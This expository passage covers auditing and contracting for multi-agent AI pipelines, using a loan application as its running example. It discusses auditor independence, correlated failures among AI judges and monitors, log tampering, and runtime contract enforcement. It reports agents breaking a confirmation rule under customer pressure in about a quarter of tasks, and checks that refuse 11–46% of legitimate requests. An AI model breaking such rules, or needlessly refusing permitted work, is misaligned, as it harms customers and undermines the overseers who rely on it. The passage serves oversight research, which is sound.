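### Judging a vendor's records before buying

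A lender choosing a vendor needs to know what records the product will produce. Nian and colleagues propose a short disclosure for this purpose, the Auditability Card. It has six questions: what actions the system records, which phases of a run the record covers, which policies an auditor can check from it, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the record from changes, and what happens when logs are missing.

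They fill in part of a card for Aegis, their own software for checking an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis records the full request, the result and the policy decision, and it signs and chains the records. The card also discloses that Aegis records little of the delegation chain above the agent that acted and cannot recover missing logs. Those are serious gaps for a pipeline, and a buyer could learn of them from the card in a minute.

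The card depends on honest answers. It also describes only one product, so a lender with four good cards could still have four logs that can't be linked. The lender should also ask every vendor which case identifier its product will accept and return.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the audit rather than the system, with separate grades from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and who could falsify the evidence undetected. They call the shared technology the substrate.

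| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the operator or provider could alter |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | A different vendor's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records whose fingerprints an outsider holds |
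| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI model, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware or with proof of the computation |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 if it used the audited system's own model to review that system's account of itself.

The column on technology addresses a risk that ordinary rules on auditors' independence miss. If the lender's auditor uses the same language model as the document reader, it may overlook the same letter. Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. If *n* reviewers have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about this many independent ones:

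*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, at which even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. The judges were rating text, so the figure may not apply to audits. A person who opens Ruiz's file and reads the letter doesn't share any software with the reader component, so even a small sample of human checks is valuable.

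They calculate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family, with the provider's logs, would catch and report 5.9% of the faults within its view. This headline figure needs more caution because they assume that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Nobody has measured either number for such an audit.

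Taking the lowest grade also hides useful differences. An outside firm that uses the audited system's model family but has well-protected records gets an overall 0, the same as a company that reviews itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the firm would catch 90% of cases in which an operator rewrote the log, and the self-reviewing company none. They require auditors to report all three grades, and readers should pay more attention to those than to the overall grade.

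### Privacy, secrecy and cost

A full record of Ruiz's application would contain her pay, her employer and her father's need for care. If every company in the pipeline held a copy, it could leak from more places. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data-protection rules that limit what companies collect, but don't resolve the conflict.

Part of the solution is to keep the documents out of the shared record. The lender could keep the letter and give the vendor only the case number and fingerprints. An auditor with the right to see the letter could then check it against its fingerprint. The lender would have to add a secret random number to short entries before fingerprinting them. Otherwise someone could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible income and find the one that matched Ruiz's.

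*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest, which is sensible for an agent that books meeting rooms. A lender that wants to save space should keep full records for a random sample of approvals as well as for refusals. If it kept them only for refusals, an auditor couldn't check whether it had approved someone else despite a low payslip.

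The minimum record contains the scorer's version, input and output but not its formula, so trade secrets are a weaker objection than vendors may suggest. The vendor can identify the version by a fingerprint. The objection is stronger for agents, because their inputs include instructions, such as Codex's briefs, that a competitor could copy. When one vendor holds the whole log, it would help to let only an independent auditor read those instructions. The problem is harder when several companies each hold part of a trace, and Nian and colleagues say it is still an open research problem how those companies can reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it.

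Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check and sign each tool call, a small delay compared with the one to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. Nian and colleagues measured this on their own software, and the figure does not include joining logs across companies.

Storage can grow quickly if the software saves every input in full, because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to its context, saving the whole context every time would take 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens. Saving only what each step added would take 100,000, and the auditor could rebuild any input from those additions. The software must also record when it shortens or summarises the context, or the rebuilt input will be wrong. Ruiz's pipeline has only a few steps, so most of its storage would go on page images, which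 the lender needs to store only once.

### The same field with different meanings

A shared format doesn't ensure that everyone understands its fields the same way. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of fields that two companies can fill in correctly but understand differently. The same problem can arise within one company, as with the two meanings of "verified" at Ruiz's lender.

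More specific fields help. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) found that an agent protocol called LDP recorded who had produced a result but not how anyone had checked it. The paper adds a field that marks a result as unverified or as verified by the agent itself, another agent, a tool or a person. The reader's amounts would then be labelled "self-verified", and the deciding agent would have less reason to assume that anyone had phoned the hospital. The label still doesn't show what the reader compared the amounts with, so the new protocol also allows references to the evidence.

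Zhang and colleagues tested how much written definitions help language models fill in the records. Some teams of agents got a form that gave only the type of each field, and others got the same form with definitions, such as which earlier message counts as a record's immediate parent. The teams with definitions gave almost complete accounts of where information had come from.

The definitions helped much less with permissions. The agents had to pass on both a claim that an action was allowed and the fact that the claim came from an untrusted source. At least one agent got this wrong in 676 of 840 runs, or 80%. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, and the stronger models now available may do better. But a lender doesn't need to rely on a model for this. When Zhang and colleagues had ordinary software record the connections between messages, those records were complete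 in every run. They gave the permission decision to a separate model that saw the actual policy, and a final software check confirmed each action before it ran. In 480 runs with each of four models, no prohibited action got through.

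## Can guarantees about components be combined into a guarantee for the whole?

Joined records show an auditor what happened in a past run. To show in advance that a system will behave acceptably, software engineers use contracts, which state what each component guarantees if its inputs meet certain conditions. If each component's guarantee satisfies the next component's conditions, the separate guarantees combine into one for the whole pipeline. This works well when engineers can state the conditions exactly, but this is often hard for language-model agents.

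### Chaining one guarantee to the next

Engineers call this method assume-guarantee reasoning. In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (2001), Rushby credits the idea to Misra and Chandy (1981) and Jones (1983). According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Pnueli later expressed it in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time.

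Large systems are easier to check one component at a time. If ten components can each be in 1,000 states, the whole system could have as many as 10³⁰ states. Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu use this approach for NASA's autonomous software in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*.

Write ⟨*A*⟩ *X* ⟨*B*⟩ to mean that any system containing component *X* satisfies *B* if it satisfies *A*. Let *X*₁ ∥ *X*₂ mean that two components run together. The basic rule is:

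If ⟨*A*⟩ *X*₁ ⟨*B*⟩ and ⟨*B*⟩ *X*₂ ⟨*C*⟩, then ⟨*A*⟩ *X*₁ ∥ *X*₂ ⟨*C*⟩

The proof is short. A system that contains both components and satisfies *A* must satisfy *B* because of *X*₁, and therefore *C* because of *X*₂.

Ana Ruiz's lender could write these contracts:

| Component | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Income estimator | Every payslip shows a full month's ordinary pay | The estimate is within $100 of the applicant's true monthly income |
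| Credit-risk scorer | The income figure is within $100 of the truth | The risk is within one percentage point of what the true income would give |
| Deciding agent | The risk is within one point of that figure | It approves up to 14%, refuses above 16% and refers the rest to a person |

Together, these guarantees would ensure that no income error puts an automatic decision on the wrong side of the lender's 15% ceiling. The scorer's guarantee is plausible for Ruiz's credit file, where a $500 error moved the risk by four points, or 0.8 points per $100. The vendor would have to show that the limit holds for every credit file.

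The auditor then looks for a guarantee that the estimator's own condition is met, and finds none. The document reader passes on amounts without explanations, so nothing in the estimator's input shows whether a payslip records ordinary pay. The auditor can find this flaw in the design by checking the contracts before anyone applies for a loan, whereas failure attribution involves looking for a faulty step in a run.

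*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that a rule of this kind is complete, meaning that if the whole system has the desired property, a suitable intermediate condition exists. However, the proof uses the other component's entire behaviour as that condition, and a vendor is unlikely to disclose all of it. A practical contract has to reveal less and still be strong enough to prove the property. For components with a limited number of states, Barringer and colleagues' software searches for a suitable condition automatically, using each failed attempt to improve the next.

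Contracts also cover only the properties that someone thought to specify. The two agents in Spera's theorem could each satisfy their contracts and still reach a forbidden result together if no contract rules it out.

### Guarantees that depend on each other

The basic rule for combining guarantees applies when the reliance between components runs in only one direction. If two components each rely on the other's guarantee, the reasoning can fail. In Rushby's example, *x* and *y* both start at 0. One component waits until *y* is 1 and then sets *x* to 1, while the other waits until *x* is 1 and then sets *y* to 1. Each can truthfully guarantee that it will eventually act if the other does, but neither ever acts. A lender would create the same deadlock if it confirmed an applicant's identity only after receiving a score, while its vendor released scores only for confirmed applicants.

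One solution is to let each guarantee depend only on what the other component did earlier. If both guarantees hold at the start, and each holds at the next step whenever the other has held so far, then both always hold. Rushby describes a control system in which clock synchronisation depends on knowing which components are active, and knowing that depends on synchronisation. Each round relies on the round before, so the dependence isn't circular. Rushby used a theorem prover to verify a rule based on this idea. The rule can't be used to prove that a faulty system is correct, but some correct systems can't be proved with it.

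Barringer and colleagues describe another problem, in which two components can make the same mistake and each assumes that the other prevents it. For example, two payment agents might each assume that the other has checked the recipient. They solve this by also checking that the two assumptions never rule out the same behaviour.

### A selection that stays fair under later rules

A contract can also cover fairness. In the earlier team examples, a hiring department couldn't tell which teams were fair without knowing how managers would later award pay. Dwork and colleagues propose that the company declare a family of permitted pay rules in advance. The hiring department then selects people by a method that stays fair under every rule in the family, so managers can later choose or change the rule within that family.

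The two stages need to share only a description of the family of permitted pay rules. For any two candidates and the teams they might join, this description gives the largest difference in pay that a permitted rule could produce. Overestimating this difference is safe but restricts hiring more. The hiring department uses the description to group team placements that every permitted rule would treat alike. It must then give similar candidates similar chances of ending up in each group.

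Dwork and colleagues construct selection methods for two families of pay rules. One family satisfies "individual interchangeability", which means that replacing one team member with another changes the pay for that place by no more than the distance between the two people. This excludes the rule that rewarded only team seven. The hiring department can be fair under every remaining rule by following one principle: if Bob is at least as likely as Alice to be hired, he must also be at least as likely to join any particular set of teammates. A company that kept pairing talented minority recruits with slightly stronger colleagues would break this principle.

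A stricter standard compares the prospects of people who have already been hired. To meet it, the company gives similar candidates similar probabilities, then flips a coin weighted by each candidate's probability. If enough candidates succeed to fill the team, it picks the team at random from them. Otherwise it starts again.

These methods choose people almost independently, so the company can't insist on two engineers and a designer. Under the other family, "quality-based treatment", managers can base pay only on how many team members come from each quality level. The company can then balance roles within each level, but it must select similar shares of people from similar levels.

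For some families of pay rules, no robust selection method exists. The guarantee also requires that managers not change the rule in response to who was hired, for example by switching to equal bonuses because they dislike the person who would get the largest one. Dwork and colleagues place most of the requirements on the first stage because requirements on future designs are nearly impossible to enforce. But the declared family is also a requirement on a future design, so an auditor would still have to check that the actual pay rule belongs to it. The proofs also assume that both stages measure similarity in the same way, which is doubtful when one stage hires engineers and the next promotes managers.

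### When each guarantee holds 99% of the time

Guarantees about language-model agents are usually statistical. Suppose each of ten components keeps its contract in 99% of cases. The chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their failure rates, which is 10%, so all ten keep their contracts in at least 90% of cases. For *m* components with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ:

share of cases in which all succeed ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)

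If ten components each succeed in 99% of cases and their failures are independent, all ten succeed in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, of cases. If all the failures fall on the same cases, the share is 99%. The independence assumption matters much more for unreliable components. Four components that each succeed in 75% of cases would all succeed in about 32% of cases if their failures were independent, but without that assumption the guaranteed minimum is zero.

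Strong guarantees also need a lot of testing. A component that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests in a row, so about 300 tests without a failure support a 99% guarantee. Without further assumptions, a 99% guarantee for the ten-component pipeline would require each component to fail at most 0.1% of the time. Supporting that would take at least 3,000 tests per component without a failure, while testing the whole pipeline from end to end would take only about 300.

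Contracts are more useful when components change. If the vendor replaces its scorer, it can retest the scorer alone, as long as the contract and the mix of applicants stay the same. Proofs can also replace some of the tests. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines proofs about some components with tests of others. On two example systems with learned components, this gave stronger guarantees for the same testing budget.

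### Why failures tend to coincide

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested whether failures are independent. They ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code scored the results. In a third of the runs, both agents used the same small Mistral model:

| | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
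|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time. The handoff may explain some of these joint failures, since one agent's bad result can spoil the next agent's work. But the pattern also appeared in setups where the agents never saw each other's output.

When components tend to fail on the same runs, a pipeline that needs all of them to succeed does so more often than the product of their success rates suggests. But a system in which one agent backs up or checks another fails more often than it would if the failures were independent. If these two agents had failed independently, at least one would have been expected to succeed in 85% of runs, but this happened in only 64%.

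Using different models helped only partly. When the second agent ran a Google model instead, both agents failed in 79% of the runs in which at least one failed. If their failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 23%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that changing the model weakened the association between the agents' failures, but that choosing one from a different vendor had no consistent further effect.

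Other studies find shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. These figures overstate the models' shared flaws, because even two ideal forecasters who both gave an event a 70% chance would both be wrong whenever it didn't happen.

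An auditor can measure how often components succeed together instead of guessing whether they are independent. Suppose three agents each succeed in 60% of runs. Given only this, all three could succeed together in anywhere from 0% to 60% of runs. If each pair also succeeds together in 46.5% of all runs, that range narrows to between 33% and 46.5%. The upper limit is 46.5% because all three can't succeed together more often than any pair does. The lower limit is 33% because the first agent's successes make up 60% of all runs, and the runs it shares with each of the other two make up 46.5%, so those two sets of runs must overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all runs.

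Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this reasoning to more agents and allow for sampling error. In one test, all four agents succeeded in 53.3% of 717 runs. Using data on pairs of agents, the researchers could guarantee a rate of only 24.6%, and adding data on groups of three raised this to 41.2%. They warn against filling the remaining gap with a standard statistical model of dependence. In the three-agent example, such a model gives 39.2% when the true figure could be 33%, and collecting more data would only make the wrong figure look more certain.

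### Contracts for language-model agents

Researchers use "contract" for requirements of very different strength. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), a contract lists what each role must receive and produce. Ruiz's document reader would satisfy such a contract by returning three amounts. *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds resource budgets and quality thresholds, and stops an agent that breaks them. In *Soteria* (2026), each tool has conditions on its inputs and outputs, and further rules cover the whole trace, such as a rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up.

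Most of these systems enforce contracts while the agent runs, because nobody can prove in advance what a language model will write. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes an agent whose contract guarantees that refunds stay within an authorised limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. The paper's software checks every tool call against the contract and blocks any that would violate it. It also reports whether the agent broke its guarantee or something outside the agent caused the condition to fail, which investigators otherwise have to infer from the logs.

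They tested this on customer-service tasks in seven areas, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while contracts still blocked 98%. The benchmark suits contracts because its rules and numerical limits are explicit. In a different test, using recorded agent behaviour, the contracts missed 13% of unsafe cases because the danger lay in the meaning of what happened rather than in the procedure. Xiao and colleagues check each contract separately and describe their work as a first step towards combining them.

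Another approach is to control which options the model has at each turn. *Concordat* (2026) tested this on airline tasks in which customers pressured the agent. A standard agent broke the rule about customer confirmation in 26% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 23% of runs with Claude Haiku. The restricted agent never broke it and completed about as many tasks.

### Limits that components share

Even exact contracts can fail to combine into a guarantee for the whole when components draw on the same limited resource. Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, studied a travel system with an itinerary planner, a budget planner and a packing system. Each component met its own constraints, but attractions, flights and hotels all had to be paid for from one budget. The system's plans were supposed to have at least a 90% chance of staying within that budget. When the components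 ran one after another, they broke a shared limit for 20.7% of the budgeted requests that had a workable plan.

Giving each component its own safety margin was so cautious that it produced a plan for only 30% of requests, compared with 60% when a single margin covered the total. When costs were treated as independent, 92% of plans overran, because prices rise and fall together. Dev and colleagues' orchestrator estimates the total first and plans components jointly only when a shared limit is tight. It then tests each plan on new cost scenarios. None of its plans failed an independent simulation, but when costs varied 25% more than assumed, only 0.7% of plans stayed within the limit.

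At Ruiz's lender, the components similarly share the deciding agent's one-point margin. If an error in her credit file could also move the risk by a point, the two errors together could move it by two or more, which is more than the margin allows, even though both components had satisfied their contracts.

### Guaranteeing "an accurate summary"

The income estimator's contract is easy to state because its output is a number, but the document reader's is harder. If "an accurate summary" means only that every statement is true, a summary with three correctly copied amounts qualifies even if it omits something relevant. The summary should also include everything relevant, but what is relevant depends on the decision.

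*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much goes wrong when a model translates requests into exact conditions. For each requirement, the model copied the original wording and wrote a condition that software could check. In tests that included deliberate tampering, the software caught 78.7% of decisions that broke a requirement, while a language-model checker caught 59.0% on the same runs. When the researchers supplied correct conditions, no violations got through, so the remaining risk came from the translation. A further set of checks, partly for missing requirements, refused between 11% and 46% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. The tasks were artificial, and all their requirements could be stated exactly, unlike a requirement such as "an accurate summary".

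A narrower output can avoid part of the problem. The reader could label each payslip "ordinary month", "unusual month" or "unclear" and quote the supporting text with its page number, instead of writing a summary. Software could then send the estimator only ordinary months and refer the other cases to a person. The "unclear" option is essential because a narrow output can lose information, as the lender's original form did. The reader and the estimator also need to use the same definition of "ordinary". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues more generally that contracts are not enough if the interface between components does not preserve meaning.

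Software can confirm that the quoted text appears on the page, but not that the reader chose the right label. *Agenra* (2026) has the same gap. Its authorisation checks run in a core with formally proved properties, and the core can confirm that a reviewer approved an action, but not that the reviewer was right to do so.

For judgements like these, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts that accept a range of outcomes, including abstaining or asking for help, and a procedure for grading them. The lender could have people label a sample of files and measure how often the reader gets them wrong. If the reader wrongly labels a month "ordinary" in 1% of applications, and the estimator and the scorer each break their contracts in 0.5%, then at most 2% of all applications can get an automatic decision based on a risk that breaks the one-point limit.

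Even with that overall figure, the reader could have a much higher error rate for applicants like Ruiz. If only 5% of applicants have an unusual month, an error rate of 1% across all applications could mean that the reader mislabels one in five of their applications. The lender would need a separate guarantee for that group, based on a sample with enough of their files.
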